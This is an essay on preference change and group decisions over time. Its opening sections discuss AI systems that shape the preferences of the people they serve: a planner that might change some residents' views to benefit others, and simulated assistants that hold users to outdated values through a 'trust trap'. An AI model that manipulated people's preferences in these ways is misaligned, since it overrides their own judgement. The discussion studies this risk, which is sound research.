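In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran treat influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They want AI systems to improve people's well-being, as the systems estimate it, within five limits. A system must not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. At the end, the person must not have too much regret about what happened. Their preferences must stay within a set distance of where they would have been under some baseline policy. Factual errors that feed into those preferences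 must not grow. The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob violates that limit, whereas a workout needn't leave Diana with any false beliefs. The limit on regret protects Bob less, because he would be content as a conspiracy theorist. Judging by final preferences has the same weakness. Neither limit settles the town's case if the fifteen simply come to love the quiet.

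The formula for the limit on distance has a flaw. Kanwal and Tran add up, over all dates, the gap between the preferences they expect the person to have and those expected under the baseline. Suppose we measure the gap in hours, and a resident gets used to ten hours of closure a week and stays used to it. She uses up another 10 units of the allowance every year, so any fixed allowance eventually runs out, although her preferences stopped changing after the first year. Kanwal and Tran intend a second cap to limit the speed of change, but it applies to the same gap, so it limits how far preferences can move, however slowly they change.

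They leave the baseline open. For teaching software it might be a human tutor, and they consider inaction a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how large the allowances should be and how to measure conflict within a person. Settling these details requires the kind of value judgement that the eight objectives also required. Separate limits still help, because a council could be strict about spreading falsehoods and more relaxed about changing habits.

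### When the planner serves many people

When many people are involved, requiring every reachable preference to approve a change gives everyone a veto. The town's 85 constant voters have one ranking each and the other 15 have two, which makes 115 rankings in all. The 40 constant opponents alone would block closing the street, and if it were already closed, the 45 constant supporters would block reopening it.

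Felt satisfaction causes a different problem in groups, where a planner can change some people for the benefit of others. When a planner changes only Bob, Bob at least enjoys the later rounds. The 45 supporters of closure need the fifteen to join them to have a majority, so they have a reason to back a planner who tries to change the fifteen's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adapting their model to groups by treating the group's combined preferences as what changes, but a single combined score could hide this conflict.

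They also warn that the best policy in Parkes and Procaccia's model might begin with something everybody dislikes, to make people agree later. But the Pareto condition that Parkes and Procaccia favour rules out such a policy, so the warning fits Kulkarni and Neth's choir better.

People also influence one another, which makes the baseline harder to define. If the council persuades a resident's neighbours, her views may change too. We then have to decide whether "without interference" means the council leaves her alone or leaves everyone alone.

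Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study such effects by simulating 1,000 people who each have an AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. At every step, the point moves slightly at random and is also pulled towards three others: the average values of the person's contacts, the values that best suit current conditions, and the assistant's estimate of the person's values. That estimate is always slightly out of date, so the assistant pulls people towards values they used to hold.

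If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and we leave out chance and other people, a person's values settle at a distance behind them of

*v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*).

Here *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast it updates its picture, and *w* is how fast the person learns from conditions. With the study's standard settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), people are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull.

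None of these assistants aims to change anyone. They reflect what their users recently wanted, and the users keep relying on them because of that agreement. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" because a person and an assistant can agree closely while both fall behind. A close match between a decision-maker and the people it serves therefore doesn't prove that it has left their preferences alone.

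The delay gets worse if institutions follow the population's average values. Suppose institutions adapt as fast as people learn. Without the assistants' pull, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the standard settings, they change at a third of that speed.

Strong social ties, by contrast, can draw groups toward values that suit neither. Suppose values of +1 best suit one group and values of −1 best suit another. If each group responds as strongly to the other as to its own circumstances, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. With much stronger ties, both settle near zero. The assistants don't affect where the groups end up, because their pull disappears once values stop moving. But if developers built one set of values into every assistant, the assistants would draw the groups together even without strong ties.

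All these results depend on the assumption that some values suit current conditions best and that people tend to learn them. Given that assumption, harm from a pull towards the past is to be expected. If the "conditions" were propaganda, the same delay would protect people. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an assistant whose pull weakens when its user falls behind. Building one would require measuring how far the user's values are from the best ones, which again requires a privileged standard.

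## Can a group be inconsistent over time although no member changes?

In the examples so far, a group's wishes changed because its members changed their minds or because some left and others joined. But a group can also abandon its plan when it has the same members and each still wants what they wanted before. This can happen simply because some members are more patient than others.

Most people value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Each person has a discount factor, like the one in the planner's calculations for the town, and less patient people have lower factors.

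### Two people and their timber

Suppose Ivan and Petra own two plots of timber, one that matures this year and one that matures in year 10. When a plot matures, they can sell it immediately, which is worth 10 to each of them, or let it grow for another year and get 12.5 each. Ivan's discount factor is 0.5 and Petra's is 0.9, so waiting a year for 12.5 is worth 6.25 to Ivan and 11.25 to Petra. Ivan therefore always prefers to sell, and Petra always prefers to wait. They choose the option with the higher average value to them when they decide.

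For the first plot, their average factor is 0.7. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 12.5 = 8.75, which is less than 10, so they sell. Seen from this year, selling the second plot in year 10 is worth 10 × (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 1.75, and selling it in year 11 is worth 12.5 × (0.5¹¹ + 0.9¹¹)/2, or about 1.96. Their joint factor between those two years is about 0.90, so they plan to wait. But when year 10 comes, their joint factor for the year ahead is 0.7 again, and they sell.

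Neither of them has changed how they rank the two options. When they made the plan, year 10 was so far away that waiting until year 11 meant a loss of less than 0.004 for Ivan and a gain of 0.44 for Petra. By year 10, his loss from waiting is 3.75 and her gain is only 1.25. Ivan's impatience therefore has more influence on the sums as the date approaches.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) call this pattern "present bias" in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. They prove that every weighted sum of people's utilities is present-biased if the people value benefits alike but have different constant discount factors. The group's discount factor gets closer to that of its most patient member as the years compared become more distant. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) extend the result to present-biased members in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*. If the members' biases can be ranked,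 the average is more biased than the least biased member.

Experts who advise governments on long-term projects disagree enough about discount rates for this to matter. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites a survey in which economists recommended an average rate of 3.96 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94. Suppose a panel averages the discount factors of two economists, one favouring 1 per cent and the other 7. It will discount at about 3.9 per cent over the coming year, but at only 1.0 per cent over a year that begins a century from now. It may therefore recommend investments for a hundred years from now that a similar panel would reject when the time came.

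### Three ways to stay the same

Ivan and Petra sell every plot as soon as it matures, so their behaviour is regular even though it is inconsistent in one sense. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

| Property | What it requires | Illustration | Do Ivan and Petra have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
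| Stationarity | At any one date, postponing both options equally doesn't change how the group ranks them | If they sell this year's plot at once, they also plan this year to sell the later plot at once | No |
| Time invariance | The group ranks options by their distance from the present in the same way whenever it decides | If they sell at once in year 0, they also sell at once in year 10 | Yes |
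| Time consistency | A plan judged best today is still judged best when its later steps fall due | If they plan to wait in year 10, they do wait | No |

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, stationarity makes the plan for the second plot match the decision on the first, and time invariance makes the two decisions match. Together they make the plan match the decision on the second plot, which is time consistency.

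A person with one constant discount factor has all three properties, but other people may have only one. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, gives the example of someone who applies the same factor to every future year but uses a different factor each time she decides. Her preferences are stationary but lack the other two properties. If Petra's factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in year 10, she would want to sell after planning to wait, and her reversal would be a real change of preference.

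### Why averaging fails

Ivan and Petra could avoid the reversal by using a constant yearly discount factor of 0.7. They would then plan to sell both plots and would do so. But this rule can lead them to a plan that both like less. Suppose they can each receive either 200 a year for three years, or 247 in the first year, 60 in the second and 300 in the third. Ivan values the uneven plan at 352 and the even one at 350, while Petra values them at 544 and 542. Both prefer the uneven plan, but at a constant factor of 0.7 it is worth 436 and the even plan is worth 438, so under the rule they would choose the even one.

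Jackson and Yariv's theorem shows that no other constant factor solves the problem, unless it belongs to one of the members. In their setting, all members experience the same stream of benefits over many years. Each member discounts future benefits by a constant factor and values larger benefits more. A "collective utility function" gives every stream a score that changes smoothly with the benefits. It must respect unanimity, so a stream scores higher than another if every member prefers it. It must also be time consistent, which for Jackson and Yariv requires that the ranking of two streams doesn't change when both are postponed equally and doesn't depend on years in which they are identical.

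Under these conditions, the group's discount factor must equal some member's. If all the members have different factors, the group must rank streams exactly as that member does. Jackson and Yariv call such a function dictatorial.

The proof starts from a result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed in 1960 that a group with such a function must discount at one constant rate. The remaining task is to find, for any factor that no member has, a change that pleases everyone but lowers the group's score. The uneven plan is a change of this kind. Compared with the even plan, it adds 47 in the first year, takes away 140 in the second and adds 100 in the third. To someone with a factor of *x*, this is worth

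47 − 140*x* + 100*x*² = 100(*x* − 0.7)² − 2.

The result is negative only if *x* is within about 0.14 of 0.7. Impatient people welcome the extra money at the start and patient people the extra at the end, so only those in between object to the lean year. If some member's factor were nearer to 0.7, a similar change with a smaller number in place of the 2 would please that member too. This version of the proof assumes that twice the benefit is worth twice as much. Jackson and Yariv's full proof doesn't assume this, and it also shows that the group must value benefits as the chosen member does.

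With only two years, this construction is impossible and a simple average of the members' discount factors works. Jackson and Yariv also use "dictator" in a weaker sense than Arrow. Pakhnin points out that their term covers anyone whose ranking matches the group's for one particular set of preferences. A rule that always followed the member with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial, even though it would follow a different person if people's patience changed.

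The difficulty also arises when people each have their own consumption instead of sharing the same benefits. For this case, Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, finds that social preferences can be stationary and respect unanimity only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make such choices on behalf of others. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between sets of payments to a group of three, and these choices determined other participants' pay. Nobody had to wait for money, because with real delays the participants' own patience and need for cash would have affected the results. Instead, the researchers assigned each group member a discount factor and reduced the value of "later" payments accordingly.

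In one pair of choices, participants first decided whether two members, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, would each receive 105 units now or 160 one period later. They then faced the same choice with both payments one period further away. A third member received 80 whatever the participants chose.

| Option | Value to the member with factor 0.2 | Value to the member with factor 0.9 | Total, including the third member's 80 |
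|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 290 |
| 160 after one period | 32 | 144 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total should choose the smaller payment in the first case and the larger one in the second. More than a third of the participants chose this way. Over three such pairs of choices, 75 per cent were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. Just under a third of participants chose as though they cared only about the total, and the rest chose as though they also disliked unequal payments.

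The experiment is good evidence that people who try to balance patient and impatient interests end up with rankings that aren't stationary. But as Millner and Heal object, it didn't test whether anyone would abandon a plan, since all the choices were one-off. To test that, the researchers would have had to let participants choose a plan, pay the group its first instalment, and then ask the participants to choose again between the remaining payments.

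### Voting instead of averaging

Majority voting would prevent the reversal over the timber. Suppose Olga, whose discount factor is 0.7, becomes a third owner. She values waiting at 8.75, so she and Ivan vote to sell in year 10, and they would have voted the same way ten years earlier. Each owner ranks the two options the same way at both times, so the vote has the same result.

Majority rule can produce cycles when the owners vote on whole streams of benefits. Jackson and Yariv prove that it does so among some streams if at least three voters value benefits alike and no majority of them shares a discount factor. They extend this result to a much wider class of voting rules. The two plans from the earlier example form such a cycle with a third plan that pays most in the first year.

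| Plan | Payments in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value to Ivan (0.5) | Value to Olga (0.7) | Value to Petra (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 200, 200, 200 | 350 | 438 | 542 |
| Uneven | 247, 60, 300 | 352 | 436 | 544 |
| Early | 297, 60, 200 | 377 | 437 | 513 |

Ivan and Petra prefer the uneven plan to the even one, Ivan and Olga prefer the early plan to the uneven one, and Olga and Petra prefer the even plan to the early one. If the owners voted on these pairs in turn at successive meetings, before any money arrived, they would replace their plan each time and end up back with the even plan. The minutes would make them look indecisive, although no owner's ranking ever changed.

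The median voter decides the hours of street closure, but may not decide between streams of payments, even when voters differ only in their patience. Streams of payments can vary in many ways at once, so the most and least patient voters can join forces against the middle. To restore the median voter's influence, Pakhnin describes a procedure in which each member proposes their ideal plan and the group votes only on those proposals. The median member's plan then wins, but the group can't consider any compromise that isn't some member's ideal.

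### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal accept that a group can't be stationary if it takes account of members with different discount factors. But they argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that gives up both can keep to its plans without making anyone a dictator.

To do this, it has to change the members' weights as time passes. If member *i* starts with weight *w*ᵢ and has discount factor *β*ᵢ, her weight in year *t* must be

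*w*ᵢ*β*ᵢᵗ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*β*ⱼᵗ.

Ivan and Petra start with half the weight each. Petra's share rises to 64 per cent after one year, 95 per cent after five and about 99.7 per cent after ten. At year 10, the joint factor for the following year is therefore about 0.90, as it was when they made the plan, so they wait. Even if Petra had started with 1 per cent of the weight, she would have 78 per cent by year 10.

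An agent that keeps putting off its plan can do much worse than one that keeps to it. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a paper on AI systems that serve several people or goals, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between play and work. A day's play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day's work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Playing today and working ever after scores 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working. But the next day the same calculation again favours one more day of play, so the agent never starts work and ends up with the worst plan of all, always playing, which scores 1.00. Pitis solves this by letting the value of play depend on what the agent has already done. Millner and Heal's weights also solve the problem, because on the second day starting work scores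 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68.

Whether this drawback is acceptable seems to depend on what the impatient member has already had. Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit a fortune at sixty and divide it equally. After ten years, the impatient twin has spent much more of her share. A planner whose weights never changed would divide the remaining money equally, giving some of the patient twin's savings to the impatient one. Most people would find this unfair, because the impatient twin has already enjoyed her money. Millner and Heal show that their shifting weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's satisfaction over the whole period, past and future, discounted to the starting date. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, also shows that such weights can result from people sharing consumption efficiently, with the impatient consuming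 more at first in exchange for less later.

But the formula reduces Ivan's weight whether or not he has received anything. Suppose there had been no first plot, and the owners had nothing to sell until year 10. Ivan would have got nothing from the partnership for ten years, and would then have 0.3 per cent of the weight. The only justification would be that ten years earlier he didn't much care about year 10. He could reply that he cares about it now, and that the rule puts his earlier preferences ahead of his present ones. The result also depends on the starting date. If the owners had begun counting in year 5, Ivan would have 5 per cent of the weight in year 10. The twins' inheritance gives them a natural starting date, but a town has no obvious year from which to start reducing the influence of its less patient residents.

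Millner and Heal think time invariance describes successive generations better. If a country discovers oil, each generation will probably decide how much to extract by balancing the views of the people then alive. Those people have no reason to accept weights based on their grandparents' patience. Millner and Heal don't argue that this would be fair. Each generation might plan for its successors to save more than it does, and those successors might then make the same plan for theirs.

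Another way out is to weaken the unanimity requirement, as Pakhnin reports. The economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke would require a planner to follow a unanimous preference only if every generation shares it, not just the present one. If people differ only in patience, the planner can then use any constant factor above that of the least patient person, including Ivan and Petra's 0.7. A planner using 0.7 would still choose the even plan against their present wishes, but people with the same tastes who took over in the second year would support that choice, since they would get 200 and 200 instead of 60 and 300. The weaker requirement makes more sense for a policy that affects a country's descendants than for two people deciding for themselves.

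### What a reversal is evidence of

If Ivan and Petra keep equal weights, they break their plan. If they let the weights shift, they follow the plan but sell the first plot at once and hold the second for a year, so a neighbour might think they had grown more patient. Their choices can look like a change of taste even though neither has changed, unless one of them decides everything or they are willing to overrule their unanimous wishes.

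Researchers can make the same mistake with data about households or whole populations. Jackson and Yariv warn that someone who estimates the preferences of an "average" person may find present bias even when every real person is consistent. Millner and Heal reinterpret a study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues in this way. Adams and colleagues took the spending as a sign of inconsistency because it didn't fit a household with fixed weights on its members and a single discount factor. But it fitted much better with consistent households whose members' weights shifted over time.

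The direction of a reversal helps show whether averaging could have caused it. A group that averages constant discount factors with fixed weights can plan to wait and then take the smaller benefit early, but it can't do the opposite in choices like the one over the timber. If Ivan and Petra had planned to sell the second plot in year 10 and then decided to wait, someone's preferences, the weights or the facts must have changed.

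A group may switch to a more impatient choice for several reasons, including a change of government, which Dong-Xuan and Bich mention as another source of inconsistent policy. To find out whether members have changed their minds, we would have to ask each of them to rank the same two options, with the same dates, when the group makes its plan and again when it abandons it. If everyone's answers are the same both times, the group can't cite a change in its members' preferences as its reason for breaking the plan. It might still have a reason to bind itself in advance, but it would then have to decide how long an earlier decision should remain binding.

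## How long does a vote go on expressing what people want?

On 23 June 2016, the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. Leave won 17,410,742 votes (51.9 per cent) and Remain 16,141,241 (48.1 per cent), according to the BBC's *EU Referendum results*. The Electoral Commission's *National turnout for the EU Referendum is announced* (2016) gives the turnout as 72.2 per cent of an electorate of about 46.5 million. So 37 per cent of the electorate voted to leave, 35 per cent voted to stay and 28 per cent did neither. The country left on 31 January 2020, and by the tenth anniversary of the vote most people thought it had made the wrong choice.

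### Regret and reversal

For the anniversary, the polling company YouGov asked people what they thought of the decision and what they wanted next. The table gives answers from *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum*.

| Question | Pro-EU answer (%) | Opposite answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Was the UK right or wrong to vote to leave? | Wrong: 57 | Right: 30 |
| Should the UK rejoin? | Support: 55 | Oppose: 34 |
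| Should it rejoin without its old opt-outs? | Support: 35 | Oppose: 43 |
| Should it have a closer relationship without rejoining the EU, its single market or its customs union? | Support: 59 | Oppose: 20 |

Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, suggests that many people who support rejoining really want to return to the position before 2016, when opt-outs kept Britain out of the euro and the passport-free Schengen area. The EU may not offer those terms, and a majority can think a decision was wrong but still oppose the only available way of reversing it.

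Other polls have found similar support for rejoining. *Five Years On* (Curtice, 2025) reports a January 2025 poll in which people with an opinion favoured rejoining by 57 to 43. *Majority of Brits would vote to rejoin the EU in referendum re-run* (Barber, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 52 per cent would have voted to rejoin and 27 per cent to stay out.

It is less certain that most adults ever wanted to leave. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026) reports that, since the referendum, more than half of Britons have consistently said they would vote to stay. Surveys like this include people who don't vote, and in Curtice's poll those who hadn't voted in 2016 preferred rejoining by 54 per cent to 24. Some of the gap between the referendum result and later polls may therefore reflect who turned out rather than a change in preferences.

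### A change of mind or a change of people?

Suppose 100 people vote 52 to 48 for leaving. Over the next ten years, 15 of them die, 10 who voted to leave and 5 who voted to remain. Fifteen young people take their places, of whom 4 favor leaving and 11 favor remaining. Leave now has 52 − 10 + 4 = 46 votes and Remain has 48 − 5 + 11 = 54, so the result has reversed even though nobody has changed their mind.

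Support for leaving was 40 percentage points higher among the voters who died than among those who replaced them. Replacing 15 per cent of the electorate therefore lowered Leave's share by 0.15 × 40 = 6 points, when it had been only 2 points above half. With that gap, replacing slightly more than 5 per cent would have been enough to reverse the result.

In *The majority opposed to Brexit has reached eight million*, Kellner estimated in December 2025 that five million people who voted in the 2016 Brexit referendum had since died, and that 64 per cent of them had voted to leave. He assumed that three million of the six million people who had reached voting age since the referendum would vote, and that they would favour rejoining the EU by five to one. He then allowed for changed minds, using YouGov's finding that 29 per cent of Leave voters and 8 per cent of Remain voters had switched sides.

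| | Remain or rejoin (millions) | Leave or stay out (millions) | Lead (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 | Leave by 1.3 |
| After deaths | 14.3 | 14.2 | Remain by 0.1 |
| After new voters join | 16.8 | 14.7 | Rejoin by 2.1 |
| After changes of mind | 19.8 | 11.7 | Rejoin by 8.1 |

In this calculation, turnover moves the lead by 3.4 million votes and changed minds by 6 million, so turnover accounts for a little over a third of the shift. Kellner leaves out the nearly 13 million people who could have voted in 2016 and didn't. If they voted now, they would probably widen the lead, though many might stay at home again.

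Frese, Härkönen and Hix reached a similar share by a different method in *Will support for Brexit become extinct?* (EUIdeas, 2022). They grouped YouGov's survey respondents by date of birth. To estimate the effect of turnover, they held each birth cohort's opinions fixed and let the cohorts' sizes change. To estimate the effect of changing opinions, they did the reverse. The share of respondents who thought leaving was right fell by about 11 points between 2016 and 2022, and turnover accounted for about 4 of those points. The other 7 include random survey error as well as real changes of mind.

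Turnover may matter less in future than these figures suggest. *Will Brexit Age Well?* finds that voters become more Eurosceptic as they age, which partly offsets the arrival of pro-European generations. It also finds large national swings that have little to do with age or generation.

Many of the Leave voters who changed their minds seem to have been disappointed by how Brexit turned out. In Curtice's poll, 44 per cent of Leave voters who thought Brexit had damaged the economy would still vote to stay out, compared with 75 per cent of other Leave voters. Like the shopkeeper who learns how a closed street affects her trade, these voters may be judging the outcome by aims they already had. But the poll can't rule out that people turned against Brexit for other reasons and then began to blame it for the economy.

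A majority can change because voters change their minds or because of turnover, when new voters replace old ones. Both happened in Britain, but in the example of the 100 voters there was only turnover. Even so, that electorate used to prefer leaving and now prefers staying, just as an orchestra can improve by replacing players even if no player improves. If what matters is congruence, a match between the decision and the present majority, the reason for the change makes no difference.

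The new majority's case against the old decision depends on why the majority changed. Voters who changed their minds after living with the result can say that it was a mistake by their own standards. New voters can object only that they disagree with it and had no vote on it. That complaint seems too weak on its own to justify another vote, because everyone lives under laws made before they could vote. It is stronger when the decision will affect them for decades and their votes would already be enough to overturn the original margin.

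### Should the country vote again?

A common argument against voting again is that a government must carry out a mandate before anyone revises it. Otherwise, the losing side could block every decision before people found out how it worked. Stockholm's voters, for example, could judge the congestion charge in 2006 because the city had tried it first.

The argument had some force in Britain before 2020, although carrying out the mandate meant acting against the polls. The Independent's *Majority of voters want Brexit to be reversed, says Britain’s leading pollster* (2026) quotes Curtice's finding that opinion began to turn within a year, and that a narrow majority opposed leaving by the time Britain left. But elections were also evidence of what voters wanted, and Cooper (2026) notes in *EU Again?* that Labour lost badly the last time it fought one on an explicitly pro-European platform.

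Britain has been outside the EU for nearly seven years, so the mandate to leave is no longer a reason to refuse a new vote. Someone could argue that governments have not carried it out properly. Many Leave voters expected immigration to fall, and YouGov found that only 36 per cent of those who still think leaving was right call Brexit a success. But if a mandate lasts until its supporters are satisfied, it may never end.

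Opponents of a new vote also worry that losers could keep demanding votes until they win. Suppose a minority has a 30 per cent chance of winning any one vote through luck or a good campaign. If it can call five votes and has to win only one, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. This would be unfair because the series stops as soon as one particular side wins. If either side could call another vote after a defeat, neither would have this advantage, though the country might never settle the question.

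The 2016 referendum was itself a repeat. In 1975, as *EU Referendum* (2016) notes, the country voted by a clear margin to stay in what people then called the Common Market. Anyone who thinks that losers should never get a second chance would have had to oppose the referendum that Leave won. Answering the worry about luck doesn't require a wait of 41 years, but it does require evidence that opinion has moved and stayed there. YouGov's surveys have consistently found since July 2022 that at least half of people think leaving was wrong, and that view has lasted too long to be a passing mood. The case for a vote on rejoining is weaker, because support for rejoining depends so much on the terms.

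People who want another vote argue that if nobody can revisit a decision, the public has no control over it, because it stays in force whatever people come to want. No law prevents Britain from applying to rejoin the EU, but Cooper observes that for nearly seven years after Britain left, no senior political leader dared to mention revisiting the decision. Voters can therefore lose control in practice even when they keep every formal power, because the politicians who could offer them the choice are afraid to.

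Andy Burnham ended this silence. In June 2026, before he became prime minister, he said that failing to respect the referendum would undermine his case for strengthening democracy (Melley and Pylas, *What to know about the legacy of Brexit*). That autumn he told Labour's conference that Brexit had done more harm than good, and confirmed the next day that future options could include rejoining the EU. In November he called it "unthinkable" to rejoin without a referendum (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham says it would be ‘unthinkable’ to rejoin EU without referendum*). Supporters of every party agree that a referendum should come first (YouGov, *If the government decides to rejoin EU*).

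Requiring a referendum to reverse a referendum treats the two decisions alike, but it lets the government choose the date, and a government that dislikes the expected result can avoid holding the vote. In June 2026, 48 per cent of people supported a second referendum and 27 per cent opposed one, according to Newswav's *Half of Britons want a second vote on Brexit*. People can also change their minds about the procedure. The same study found that only 43 per cent thought it had been right to hold the first referendum, down from two thirds in 2016.

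A new vote also couldn't restore everything lost through the old one. Britain may have lost its opt-outs permanently, much as the town would lose its lime trees. Kellner points out that a similar arrangement is possible, since several member states still don't use the euro, but the other members would have to agree to it.

### Binding later voters

A country could try to avoid these disputes by deciding in advance how long a decision will stand. Thomas Jefferson thought there was a natural limit. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that constitutions, laws and public debts should expire after that time unless the living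 renewed them. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, since factions and unequal representation can prevent a majority from using it.

Madison replied that the dead also leave benefits, so it may be fair for them to leave the debts that paid for those benefits. He feared that if every law expired on a fixed date, property would become insecure as the date approached. He also thought that people who leave a law in place can be taken to consent to it. Cooper's description of the years of silence about Brexit counts against this last point, since voters may leave a decision in place only because nobody offers them an alternative.

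On Jefferson's timetable, the 2016 result would expire in 2035. Yet Kellner's figures suggest that turnover in the electorate had erased the Leave majority within ten years, long before half the voters would have died. How long a majority lasts depends on its size and on how much the generations disagree, so no single period would suit every vote.

The most influential case for binding later voters is an analogy with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster developed the analogy in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In constitutional precommitment, a people that knows it may act in panic or anger adopts a constitution that makes some decisions hard to take quickly. Sweden's parliament, for example, must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. If Britain had required a second referendum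 two years after the first, opinion might already have turned by the time people voted.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted his own comparison between a society adopting a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses bound only himself, whereas the people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including their political opponents and people not yet born. They often write constitutions during crises, when their judgement is least reliable. Ulysses also had sailors to keep him tied, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution, so a determined majority may be able to override it.

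Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), objected that the comparison treats disagreement as weakness. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before a party knows that she will be drunk later and that her judgement will be worse. Waldron contrasts her with Bridget, who settles on a strict religious faith after years of doubt, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Months later her doubts return and she asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he is taking sides between two views she has held sincerely, not protecting her from a weakness.

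Former Leave voters seem more like Bridget than like the drinker, since they have had years to think about the evidence. A rule forbidding them to vote again would favour their earlier judgement just because it came first. But Waldron was mainly objecting to courts enforcing constitutional rights against elected legislatures. His objection has less force against a rule of delay like Sweden's, which leaves the final decision with voters and only requires them to make it twice.

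### When a group can't agree to bind itself

Even a group that wants to bind itself may be unable to agree on how. In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) explain when this happens. A 2015 version of the paper illustrates the problem with Rome's metro, where digging a new line may uncover ancient ruins. Three groups of equal size first vote on whether to dig. If they dig and find ruins, they vote again on whether to finish the metro or preserve the ruins. In this example, the chance of finding ruins is one half, and the numbers show what each outcome is worth to each group.

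| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't dig | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dig and finish the metro whatever turns up | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Dig, but preserve any ruins | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The last row averages the two possibilities. If the ruins replace the metro, they are worth −2 to group A, 3 to group B and 1 to group C. B and C would therefore vote to preserve any ruins the diggers found. A and C can foresee this, and digging has a negative value for both, so they vote against it and Rome builds nothing.

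Whichever plan the city proposes to commit to, including a promise to finish the metro, a majority prefers another. A and B prefer finishing the metro to not digging, B and C prefer digging and preserving any ruins to finishing the metro, and A and C prefer not digging to digging and preserving any ruins. This is a Condorcet cycle, like the one among the citizens at war, but here the options are whole plans.

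The theorem in *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2018, *Journal of Political Economy*) generalises the example to groups that take a series of yes-or-no decisions, where earlier decisions and chance events can affect what people want, what they know and how much power they have. It assumes that voters look ahead and are never indifferent between the two choices. The "unbound" plan is the one that results when the group decides each question as it arises. If some commitment beats the unbound plan, both belong to a cycle. If one plan beats every other, it produces the same results as the unbound plan, so the group does not need to commit to it.

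The argument starts from the last decision where a plan differs from the unbound one. The people with the power to make that decision would prefer the unbound plan's choice, so changing the decision to match gives a plan that beats the original. Repeating this for each earlier difference gives a chain of plans, each beating the one before it, that ends at the unbound plan. If the original plan beats the unbound plan, the chain closes into a circle. In Rome, the chain runs from finishing the metro to preserving the ruins to not digging.

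This argument requires what Roessler and colleagues call "power consistency". If two plans differ only in one later decision, the people who can impose one plan over the other in advance must be the same people who could impose that decision when the time came. In Rome, B and C have a majority on the ruins at both times. The condition doesn't require majority rule. If a body of archaeologists will decide what happens to the ruins, it must also decide between plans that differ only over the ruins.

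The cycle can block a plan that everyone prefers to doing nothing. Suppose that after digging, the Romans could also choose a modest scheme worth 0.5 to every group, whatever they found. All three groups would prefer it to not digging. But A and B would vote for the metro instead, and B and C would vote for the ruins instead if there were any. The city therefore still votes not to dig.

### Why one inconsistent person differs

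A single person who expects to change her mind can often benefit from committing herself in advance. Suppose Nadia is thinking on Sunday about buying running shoes. She would most like to buy them and run on Monday, and would least like to buy them and stay in bed. But she knows that on Monday she will prefer to stay in bed, so she doesn't buy them. If she could arrange on Sunday for a friend to make her run, she would buy the shoes and run, which is what she most wants on Sunday.

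Power consistency fails here because Nadia's Sunday self chooses the plan alone, although her Monday self would otherwise decide whether to run. If her Monday self already had that power on Sunday, the cycle would return. Sunday's self would choose running over no shoes, and no shoes over unused shoes, but Monday's self would choose bed over running once she had the shoes. Commitment works for Nadia only if her earlier preferences overrule her later ones, and Pettigrew's weights are meant to determine whether they should.

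The theorem allows for habits and addictions, so people may enjoy different things after different decisions. But all voters must judge whole courses of events by an unchanging standard. The town's fifteen swing voters meet this condition if they only learned to use a car-free street, as Stigler and Becker would suppose. If their standards changed, they are more like Nadia. A vote today to bind the town would then work partly because their later selves had no say in it.

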